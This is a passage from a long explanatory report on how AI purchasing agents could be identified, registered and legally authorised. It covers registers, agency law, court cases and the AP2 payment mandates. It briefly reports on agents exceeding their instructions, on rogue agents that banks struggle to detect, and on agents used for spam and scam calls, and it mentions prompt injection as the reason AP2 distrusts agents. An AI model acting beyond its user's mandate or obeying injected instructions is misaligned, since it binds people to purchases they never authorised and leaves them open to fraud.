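GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending the chain with an Agent Mandate Credential. In its example, a chief financial officer gives one to an agent that moves money between currencies. The credential sets out which kinds of transaction the agent may make, up to what amount, with whom and until when. When the agent orders a transfer, it sends the payment company the whole chain. The company checks every link, makes sure that nobody has withdrawn the credential, and compares the transfer with the limits.

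In this design, the agent would be identified by an entry in the signed log that records the officer's keys rather than by an identity of its own, so it would be linked to that officer from the start. GLEIF considered giving the agent a role credential like an employee's, but leans towards the log because a log entry doesn't imply that the agent holds a position in the company.

GLEIF has an obvious interest in new uses for its code, and its chief executive has promoted the general idea on the foundation's blog. Kech (2026) noted in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that a flight booking by an agent looks ordinary from the outside. A week later, Kech (2026) argued in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the law already assigns responsibility, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation stands behind an agent and who authorised it.

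So far this is a design. The working paper is not an official GLEIF position. Its two pilots, for supplier payments and for buying data about business partners, are concepts without results. Nobody has defined the exact format of the new credential. Payment companies also have no standard way to receive and check the chain, and GLEIF says the model cannot scale without one. The supplier-payment pilot would exclude chains of several agents, so it would not test an arrangement like Ana's.

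The larger gap is that Ana has no LEI, because the system covers organisations and people who run a business, not private individuals buying plane tickets. The booking company could get a vLEI, and one of its officers could sign for its agent. The airline would then know for certain which company ran the software, but nothing about Ana or her instructions.

For that, Ana would need someone to vouch for her key, such as her bank, her assistant's provider or her government. EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, which can hold proof of who they are. But Otsuka and colleagues note that the wallet was designed for citizens rather than agents, so proving that Ana sent this agent would need something more. Her entry also could not be public the way an LEI record is. Companies already publish their names and addresses in business registers, but few people would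 want strangers to be able to look up their assistants.

### What an entry would name

Company registers rely on a shared understanding of what a company is, but it is unclear what an agent is. GLEIF points out that an agent's identity may depend on its model, the software that coordinates it, its tools or its mandate, and that any of these can change.

An entry in a register of agents could name at least five things. It could name the model, using the name its developer sells it under. It could name the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which a register could identify by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file. It could also name a single running copy, an account, or a deployment, meaning a provider's service with its instructions, tools and current model. The table shows what happens to each when the software changes or is copied.

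| Entry names | Somebody copies it | The provider updates it | The provider swaps the model | A thousand copies run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The copy has the same name | The name may hide the change | The entry is now wrong | One entry |
| Weights | The copy has the same fingerprint | Any change to the weights needs a new entry | New entry | One entry |
| Running copy | New entry | New entry if the copy restarts | New entry | A thousand entries |
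| Account | A copy with the same login looks the same | Entry unchanged | Entry unchanged, so the swap is invisible | One entry if they share a login |
| Deployment | New entry if somebody else runs the copy | Same entry, if the provider reports the new version | Same or new entry, depending on the rules | One entry |

The fingerprint is the most exact of these, but it identifies only the model's weights, so it wouldn't change if the booking company told its agent to favour one airline. Many developers also keep their weights secret, so the airline couldn't compute the fingerprint itself and would have to trust the developer's figure.

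*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by combining the fingerprint with the agent's keys, a record of how it normally behaves, and a link to the responsible human. If a provider secretly swapped the model, the agent's behaviour should no longer match the record. But agents' behaviour also varies for harmless reasons, so the comparison must allow some variation, and a careful attacker might stay within that limit.

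Giving each running copy of an agent a permanent public entry would fill the register with entries for software that stopped running minutes after it was registered. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. Cloud systems can already give each running program its own short-lived credential.

A venue that limits each buyer to four concert tickets needs to count the principals behind the agents, and it can't work out that number from a description of the software alone. A thousand copies of an agent should count as one buyer if they all work for one fan, but as a thousand buyers if each works for a different fan. Counting register entries for the model, the weights or the deployment would give one buyer in both cases, while counting entries for running copies would give a thousand in both. Counting accounts works better, provided that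 each fan has only one.

A workable register of agents would probably need a lasting entry for each deployment, a serial number for each running copy, and a link to the people responsible. GLEIF suggests a similar lasting entry, in which the core identifier stays the same while the details attached to it change, and the record shows when a given configuration had authority to act.

It is less clear which party the link should point to. At a workshop for the GLEIF paper, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counted five parties in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company that runs the agent, the payment start-up and the bank. If an entry named only one of them, an investigator would have to find the other four.

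### Serial numbers for conversations

*IDs for AI Systems* describes an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, or user session. Similarly, "Boeing 747" describes a type of aircraft, and a tail number identifies one plane with its own maintenance history. The identifier comes with, or links to, other information such as test results, past incidents and the identifiers of related instances.

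Chan and colleagues work through the awkward cases one by one:

- If a user reopens a saved conversation, it keeps its identifier, because what happened earlier may explain what it does next.
- If a conversation splits into two branches, each gets a new identifier that links back to the original.
- If several instances combine into one system, the combination gets a new identifier with links to its parts.
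- If the provider changes the underlying model, or a user trains it further, the system part of the identifier changes.

These rules work fairly well for copying that the provider can see. A user can get around them by pasting an old conversation into a new one, or by building a system at home that combines two providers' instances. To detect this, a provider would have to compare its users' conversations, a step Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses.

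In one scenario, a malfunctioning agent floods discussion forums and other services with messages. Each service could block the agent's access token, but that would stop the agent only on that service. If the services all report the same identifier to the provider, the provider can see that the complaints concern one agent and shut it down.

In another example, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police trace the linked identifiers back to the user who started the original agent. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might have found the same person through IP addresses, so the identifiers might only save time.

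The identifiers would help reconstruct what happened with Ana's ticket. The airline could give her the booking agent's identifier, which would link to the assistant's, and the two providers could look up the right conversations.

The paper recommends only limited experiments. For example, a service could admit agents without an identifier but restrict how often they may use it. For people who run agents on their own computers, the paper suggests an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. More than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

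### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an agent's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart by their goals so that the law can penalize the agents themselves.

They explain the second task with twin sisters, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either one prospers, punishing just one won't work, and the law should treat them as a single agent. A thousand copies of an agent could be like either pair of twins, and nobody can reliably tell which by looking at the software.

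Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys.

The owner would give a managing agent the A-corp's secret key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's act, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions. A court would not have to decide how many agents had been involved, because the law would recognize only the A-corp.

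The proposal uses financial incentives to address thick identification. An agent needs computing power and other resources to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold them, so any damages the A-corp paid would leave its agents with fewer resources. Arbel and colleagues expect managing agents to share broad permissions only with agents that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that share them with other agents to run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with consistent goals.

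The argument for thin identification is by far the stronger of the two, because a register of owners and keys would resemble systems that already work, such as company registers and website certificates. The prediction that A-corps will organise themselves into coherent agents relies mostly on economic reasoning and a comparison with ordinary firms. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties, but it falls far short of showing how a company run by thousands of agents would develop.

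They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle never had the chance to choose a registered one. Some agents would present false credentials, some customers would prefer anonymity, and some businesses would rather not ask. The proposal therefore puts duties on both sides:

- Agents that take economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp and show its credentials.
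- Businesses and platforms that deal with agents would have to check those credentials, much as banks check customers.

A business that failed to check an agent's registration could become jointly liable for the damage the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. A lighter version of the scheme would apply these duties only in fields such as finance and healthcare.

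Ana could still buy a ticket herself without new paperwork, but her assistant would need an A-corp to buy one for her. The paper's household example is "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291", so Ana would presumably need to own a company to have software book her holiday. Unless a provider handled the formalities, she might find it easier to book the flight herself.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each connected to one or more identified legal persons, instead of turning them into companies. This is closer to how states register ships and cars, and Ana would not need a company. However, the register would not let the law penalise the agent separately from the people behind it, which the A-corp's thick identity is mainly meant to allow.

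### Cost and evasion

GLEIF estimates that a computer can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has a copy of the keys from a recent lookup. If it must fetch all the information anew, the check takes several seconds.

Agents might handle about 28 million everyday purchases a day in the United States, such as rides and grocery orders. At that volume, the work would occupy one server for less than a day in the first case and thousands of servers for a day in the second. GLEIF expects real systems to need between tens and a few hundred servers. Stored information saves money but may be out of date, which matters if somebody has just withdrawn an agent's authority.

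The cost of checking credentials matters more when payments are very small. On x402, a system that agents use to pay for data and online services, the average payment in May 2026 was about $0.39, according to figures in the same paper. If a million agents each made 10,000 such payments a day, the cost of checking four credentials for each payment could approach or exceed the payment's value. A register is therefore much easier to justify for Ana's flight than for a single weather forecast.

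Evasion is the more serious objection. An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages, as most did in Forter's count, has to show a registration only if the shop recognises it as an agent. If shops became liable for every unregistered agent they missed, they might demand identification from everyone, although Arbel and colleagues promise that people who shop for themselves will face no new burdens.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested requiring identifiers from visitors who fail a test meant to tell humans from software. They conceded that software was already getting better at passing such tests. They also noted that a registered user could lend an identifier or pass on what the agent bought, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. A user who lent an identifier would risk its reputation, but someone who had bought an anonymous shell company to register the agent would have little reputation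 to lose.

### Privacy and the sealed name

An identifier can expose a person even if it doesn't contain their name. If Ana's assistant showed the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a bookshop, the three could combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues worry that businesses and political groups could use such profiles to influence particular assistants, and through them their users. The provider's internal list of who is behind each identifier would also attract thieves and overreaching governments. Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper adds that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents.

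One reply is that the counterparty doesn't need the name. An issuer could check who Ana is, keep her name on file and give her assistant a credential that omits it. Arbel and colleagues compare this with paying by card, where the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank reveals the cardholder only if legally compelled. In their scheme, the credential would identify the A-corp, and investigators could later learn who is behind it if they needed to.

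This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, which calls for transparent ownership and says that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". If anyone can look up the owner of A-corp #47291, leaving Ana's name out of the credential gives her little protection. The register would have to keep the names of private owners in a closed section, which it does not need to do for companies.

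GLEIF describes a more technical version of the same idea in zERC20, a system for private digital payments that plans to introduce "view keys". On a legally binding request, its operator could give investigators a key that reveals only one account's history, without the account holder's consent. Other methods can prove that a spending limit is high enough without revealing the limit.

The airline, the pharmacy and the bookshop can still compare identifiers when the name is sealed. To prevent this, the issuer would have to give each shop a different identifier and keep the list that connects them. The shops would then learn less, but the issuer would know more about Ana's purchases than any shop would, and a court order or a break-in could expose all of it at once.

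Legal process is also slow, and it costs more than most purchases. Few airlines would go to court over a disputed €385 ticket to find out who the customer was. Card payments avoid this because the shop can send its side of a dispute to the cardholder's bank without learning anything more about the cardholder, and the card network's rules determine who pays. An issuer that held Ana's name would need to handle claims in the same way, or whoever suffered a small loss would have to bear it.

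## Powers of attorney and the law of acting for another

The airline could use a register to find out which company runs the booking agent, and a fuller register could also show that Ana is behind the purchase. Neither would settle whether Ana has to pay for flights booked for the wrong weekend. Courts answer that question for human helpers, such as brokers and shop assistants, with the law of agency, the rules on when one person's acts bind another.

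The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the usual summary of the American rules. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published it in 2006. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do. English law is similar in outline.

### How one person comes to bind another

Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, agency starts when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees to do so. There is usually a third party too, a point Desai (2026) makes by quoting the Restatement in an article on AI agents. Several agency rules exist to protect that third party.

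If Ana had given the Lisbon job to Rui, a travel adviser, instead of to software, Rui would be her legal agent. Under the test in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, he would have actual authority if, when he bought the ticket, he reasonably believed from what Ana had communicated that she wanted him to buy it. Her private wishes would not decide the matter. In a year when 1 May falls on a Sunday, people can disagree about which weekend is the second in May. If Rui counted only full weekends and booked a week later than Ana meant, he might well have had actual authority, in which case Ana would owe the airline €385.

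Apparent authority depends on what the airline could reasonably believe. Suppose Ana once wrote to the airline that Rui books all her trips. This time she privately tells him to spend at most €400, but he spends €600. The contract still binds her because her letter led the airline to reasonably believe that Rui could buy the ticket. Rui's own claim that he worked for Ana would not have been enough, because the airline's belief would then have come from him rather than from Ana.

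Ana can also approve a purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this by saying so, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if she accepts the purchase, such as checking in for the flight. The law then treats the purchase as authorised from the start. She has to know the important facts when she approves, and she can't keep the outbound flight while rejecting the return.

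If none of these rules binds Ana, Rui may be liable to the airline himself. Someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. This promise is called the warranty of authority. If Rui lacked authority, he owes the airline its loss, including the profit it would have made, even if he honestly believed he had authority. He is not liable if the airline knew he lacked it, or if he had made clear that he was not promising he had it.

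The airline can therefore nearly always claim against either Ana or Rui. If apparent authority makes Ana pay for a purchase she had forbidden, she can claim against Rui for disobeying her.

### What a power of attorney adds

A power of attorney is a signed document in which one person, the principal, names a legal agent and describes what the agent may do. The agent can show it to strangers, unlike authority given only in a private phone call. In the United States, the principal usually also acknowledges the signature before a notary, who checks the signer's identity. The law then presumes that the signature is genuine.

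A general power of attorney covers most of a person's affairs, and families often use one when a parent can no longer manage money. A limited power covers one task, such as selling a particular house. Courts have traditionally read these documents narrowly, so a power to sell a house does not include a power to give it away. *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Alberta, a broker whom Sam appoints to find a buyer for his land at no less than $150,000. Alberta finds a buyer at $160,000 and signs the contract of sale. Her signature does not bind Sam, even though the price exceeds his minimum, because he appointed her only to find a buyer.

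The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model statute that more than half of US states have enacted in some version, makes it easier to predict how a power of attorney will be read. A principal can grant authority over a whole subject, such as banking, and the statute lists the many acts that subject includes. The principal must expressly authorize some dangerous acts, including making gifts and changing who inherits an account.

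A bank that receives such a document can't know what the principal intended or whether the legal agent is about to misuse the power. The Act therefore protects a bank that accepts an acknowledged power in good faith. Unless the bank actually knows otherwise, it may assume that the power is valid and that the legal agent is acting within it. If it has doubts, it can demand that the legal agent certify the facts under penalty of perjury.

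A credential that lets Ana's assistant buy one return flight for up to €400 looks a lot like a limited power of attorney. But the Act defines the holder of a power as a person, which includes companies and excludes software. The threat of a perjury charge also wouldn't deter her assistant.

### Why the law treats a program as a tool

The Restatement also allows only a person to be a principal or a legal agent, and a comment describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other malfunctioning tool. The comment begins with "at present", which leaves some room for change.

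Legislators had already reached much the same result in a different way. When companies began to trade through software in the 1990s, people worried that a contract might be void because no human had agreed to it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, now law in every state except New York, removed that doubt. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only in countries that enact it.

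| Rule | Whose act is it? | What happens to an output nobody expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The user's | The user answers for it, as for any faulty tool |
| UETA | The act of the person who used the program | The contract can stand; there are narrow exceptions for errors |
| E-SIGN | Left to other law | No rule of its own |
| UNCITRAL model law | Whoever the parties agreed on, otherwise the person who uses the system for that purpose | The other side can't rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that |

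E-SIGN is the weakest of these on the point that matters to Ana. It bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because a program helped make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, but it doesn't explain when an action is attributable.

UETA has an exception that would have helped Ana if she had booked the flight herself. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's program can sometimes undo the transaction, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly and keeps no benefit. The mistake has to be the individual's own, and Ana made none, so she has probably lost this protection by delegating the purchase.

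A second exception in UETA may become more useful. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. If the airline had agreed to check tickets against signed credentials and had ignored Ana's dates, she would have a fairly good argument. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court for an AI agent.

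The UNCITRAL rule would protect Ana if her agent showed the airline a €400 limit and then bought a €2,000 ticket, because the airline should have known that she did not expect the purchase. It would not protect her from the €385 ticket for the wrong weekend, because nothing about that purchase warned the airline of a mistake. It is also unclear who "uses" the booking agent: Ana, her assistant's provider or the company that runs the booking agent. The most natural reading is probably that Ana uses the whole arrangement to buy a ticket, but a court could disagree.

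### An odd price, a chatbot and a hiring tool

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the best-known judgment on an automated contract that nobody intended. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with a program that supplied many of the prices. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it stopped receiving outside prices and the exchange ran short of offers.

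B2C2, a trading firm, had given its software a fallback price for a market like this of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. The exchange's software then calculated that two other customers no longer had enough security for their loans and automatically bought ether for them. B2C2 was almost the only seller left, so it received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

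Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. No human on either side knew about the trades when they took place, so the majority examined what the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew and intended, from the time of writing until the trades. They found that he had not foreseen that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and had not meant to exploit such a mistake. B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and to such a trader a price 250 times too high would have looked like an obvious error.

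The majority's test suits software that always does exactly what its programmer wrote, as B2C2's did, but it is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. No engineer at the booking company chose the third weekend in May or set a rule that led to it, so there is little in anyone's mind to examine. Mance's test does not need a programmer, and it resembles UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions. It seems the better test for AI agents, although it would not help Ana either, because a reasonable person at the airline would have seen an ordinary sale.

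The dispute in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot incorrectly replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

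The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned carelessly given information, not a purchase. But it rejected the argument that a company would most like to use when its agent misbehaves. Blycha and colleagues argue against a subtler version of it. They point out that in negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if its general kind is, even when nobody could predict how it would happen. A company that knows its agents sometimes exceed their instructions can't defend itself by showing that it did not expect a particular mistake.

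They also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, from the same year, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, the vendor of an AI tool for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged legal agent was the company, and the software was its instrument. The ruling came at an early stage and under anti-discrimination law, so it does not establish that Ana's provider is her legal agent, but it does show that a court can find that the company behind a program is a legal agent.

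### What is missing when there is no legal agent

If Rui recommends an airline because it secretly pays him a commission, he breaks his duty of loyalty to Ana. She can usually recover the commission from him, even if the ticket was no worse than the alternatives. Rui also owes her care and obedience, and he must tell her what she would want to know about the job.

Ana's assistant owes her none of this. Its provider owes her what consumer law and the contract require, and the provider usually writes the contract. A provider that earns more from one airline than from another has a reason to avoid a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought hard about making a system do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the third parties who deal with the system, both of which are central to the law of agency.

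Even a clear duty might be hard to enforce. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies for an unfaithful legal agent (incentives, monitoring and penalties) may not work on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at enormous speed and scale. A commission can motivate Rui and fear for his reputation can restrain him, but neither incentive has much effect on software unless it reaches the people who build the software.

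The airline also loses a remedy. Suppose an attacker hijacks a booking session and buys a ticket in Ana's name, and a court decides that the purchase was not her act. With Rui, the airline could have claimed against him under the warranty of authority, without proving carelessness. Here it would have to find the attacker or prove that the booking company was careless.

The simplest fix would be to make the provider the user's legal agent, by contract or by statute. The rules already exist, and Ana would have a company to sue for disloyalty or disobedience. But agency requires the provider's consent, and few providers will volunteer to guarantee every purchase their software makes. A statute could impose the duty without their consent, but providers would then presumably charge for it or restrict what their agents can do. A statute also wouldn't help someone who runs a freely available model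 at home, because there may be no provider.

A more radical idea is to make the software itself a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that pay for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because manufacturers might use the new status to escape their own liability. In 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. A legal person without money is also no use to someone with a claim. American maritime law lets people sue a ship and have it seized and sold, but a copy of a booking agent has no comparable value.

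Arbel and colleagues try to solve this with their AI-run A-corp, which would have assets to pay with. They argue that holding only humans liable won't be enough, since agents already make countless decisions "that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies". The A-corp would also simplify questions of authority, because only acts carrying its digital certificate would bind it. Courts would rarely need to ask what the airline reasonably believed.

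That clarity could hurt counterparties. If an agent misled one without showing a certificate, the counterparty would apparently have no contract claim against the A-corp, even if it reasonably believed the agent. The A-corp's human owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, a claimant would depend on the A-corp's assets, and somebody would have to set a minimum for those. It is also unclear why an A-corp would be loyal to Ana, since the proposal's incentives push it to protect its own resources.

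For a €385 ticket, a duty on the provider looks like the most useful of these proposals, because it adds a solvent company that can be held liable and needs no new kind of legal person. The case for the A-corp is stronger for agents that run unsupervised for months.

### Whether a counterparty must accept the agent

A valid mandate is of no use at a bank that won't accept it. Banks often rejected powers of attorney or insisted on their own forms, and many states responded by penalising unjustified refusal.

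*Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* (Utah Code, 2025) gives a bank seven business days to accept an acknowledged power of attorney or to ask for a certificate, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. Once the bank gets what it asked for, it has five more business days to accept. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Michigan Compiled Laws, 2023) also forbids a bank to insist on a different form for authority the document already grants. A bank that refuses without a valid reason faces a court order to accept and has to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees.

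A bank has fairly broad grounds for refusing a power of attorney. It may refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the act, or if it would not have had to deal with the principal in the same circumstances. Idaho Statutes' *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* also allows refusal when someone has reported to the adult protection office that the legal agent may be abusing the principal. Some states require banks to accept fewer kinds of documents. West Virginia Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged statutory form power of attorney* covers only military powers of attorney and documents that follow the state's form.

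Banks treat AI agents very differently. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Customers had typically given an agent their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid even if the customer consents. Some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed an agent's actions, and one executive said the bank struggled even to tell authorised agents from rogue ones.

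Mills found that most of the banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. With that access, an agent could see Ana's balance but not spend it. Budgeting apps already have this kind of access.

The law requires a bank to accept a power of attorney, but it also protects the bank if the document turns out to be defective. A bank that lets an AI agent move money gets no comparable protection, and consumer payment law may make it refund the customer, which helps explain the refusals. Forcing banks to accept AI agents without changing those rules would be unfair to the banks and probably unsafe for customers.

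Ana could try to get around the block by signing a power of attorney that names her assistant's provider, which qualifies as a person because it is a company. The Act compels a bank to honour that authority, but probably not to let software log in with Ana's password. The provider would also take on a legal agent's duties, which it has good reason to avoid.

European payment law offers a closer precedent. It gives customers the right to start payments through an outside firm, and their bank may block that firm only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. In return, the firm must be licensed or registered, identify itself to the bank, and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. A duty to accept agents could work the same way, although it would then favour providers large enough to get a licence.

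### Amazon against Perplexity

Shops have more freedom than banks to choose their customers, and Amazon has gone to court to block an AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect because of temporary stays, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

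Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the case depended on who accesses a page when an agent opens it, which is close to Ana's question. At the hearing in June, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

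The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on 4 August that the user had opened the page. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the judges, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The opinion, quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so the Assistant itself could not have accessed anything.

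This matches the Restatement's view of programs, but the judges kept the ruling narrow. They wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The result might differ for an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its provider's servers. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the one acting once it crosses some invisible line.

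Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint in the lower court, where the case continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

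The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords. The August ruling doesn't stop Amazon from blocking Muse. The court decided that Perplexity shouldn't be treated as a likely hacker on the facts of that case, but an agent has no right to be served.

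The ruling may even create legal risk for users. The judges observed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Muse's users saw a message saying that they had agreed to those terms. If the user counts as the visitor, the user is responsible when the agent's visit breaches the terms. Goldman notes that people could face legal claims for failing to check, site by site, whether their agents are allowed. Ana would have to read the airline's conditions before sending her assistant there, even though she wanted the assistant to handle that kind of chore.

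## Payment mandates that software can check

A payment mandate permits certain payments from one account or card, so it can be short and regular enough for software to check. A power of attorney covers much more, and a bank may need days and a lawyer's opinion to decide whether to accept one. Europeans have used one kind of payment mandate, the direct debit mandate, for decades.

### Loose limits and a right to refunds

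When Ana moved into her flat, she signed a direct debit mandate for her electricity company. In the standard scheme for euro payments, the form contains her name and account number, the company's name and identifier, a reference number, and whether the company may collect money once or repeatedly. The company keeps the form, and Ana's bank normally receives only the form's details with each collection.

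The form sets no maximum amount and no end date. The company has to tell Ana what it will collect, usually 14 days in advance, and she can ask her bank to cap the amount or block the company. But if she hasn't done so and a faulty meter produces a €900 bill, nothing in the mandate stops the company from collecting it.

Ana's main protection is her right to a refund. For eight weeks after a collection, she can get the money back from her bank without giving a reason, and if she never authorised the payment, she has 13 months. Her bank recovers the money from the company's bank, which recovers it from the company, so banks have good reason to be careful about which companies they allow to collect. Ana still owes the company for the electricity she used, but she keeps the money while they dispute the bill.

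This refund right does more than the signature to make such loose limits tolerable. Businesses that use the scheme's business version give up this right for payments they authorised, and in return their bank must check each collection against the mandate.

An eight-week refund would be harder to offer on everything an agent buys. The electricity company can send Ana another bill, but an airline would have to recover fares from passengers who flew to Lisbon and then claimed a refund. The protocols for agents are closer to the business scheme, with tighter limits and a check of each payment.

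### Two mandates, open and closed

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps an airline recognise an agent, while AP2 is meant to show what the agent's user allowed it to buy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the current version, 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

This version has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, and a closed mandate covers one exact purchase.

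| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Acceptable shops and items | Highest amount, acceptable payees and cards |
| Closed | One exact order, signed by the shop | The exact amount, payee and card for that order |
| Who checks it | The shop | The user's digital wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

If Ana is present when her assistant has found a flight, she sees the finished order and approves two closed mandates. The purchase takes more steps if she wants the assistant to buy the ticket without her. In this example the assistant does not delegate the purchase to another agent, because version 0.2 does not cover passing on a mandate.

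1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and puts its own public key in both.
2. An approval screen, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, shows Ana the limits. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the screen's software has both mandates signed. Ana can now put her phone away.
3. The assistant puts together an order with an airline, and the airline signs the order.
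4. The assistant writes two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own secret key.
5. Ana's digital wallet receives both payment mandates. It checks the signatures and compares the purchase with her limits. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this order.
6. The airline checks both checkout mandates in the same way and passes the token to its payment processor, which makes sure that the token belongs to the order.
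7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

The approval screen must run on ordinary software, without a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

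### What ties the pieces together

AP2 links these documents with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the text does. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the airline's signed order, so someone who steals the payment mandate can't use it to pay for a different order. Each closed mandate also contains a hash that ties it to its open mandate, so no one can pair it with looser limits. The open mandates contain the assistant's public key, so only the assistant can use them.

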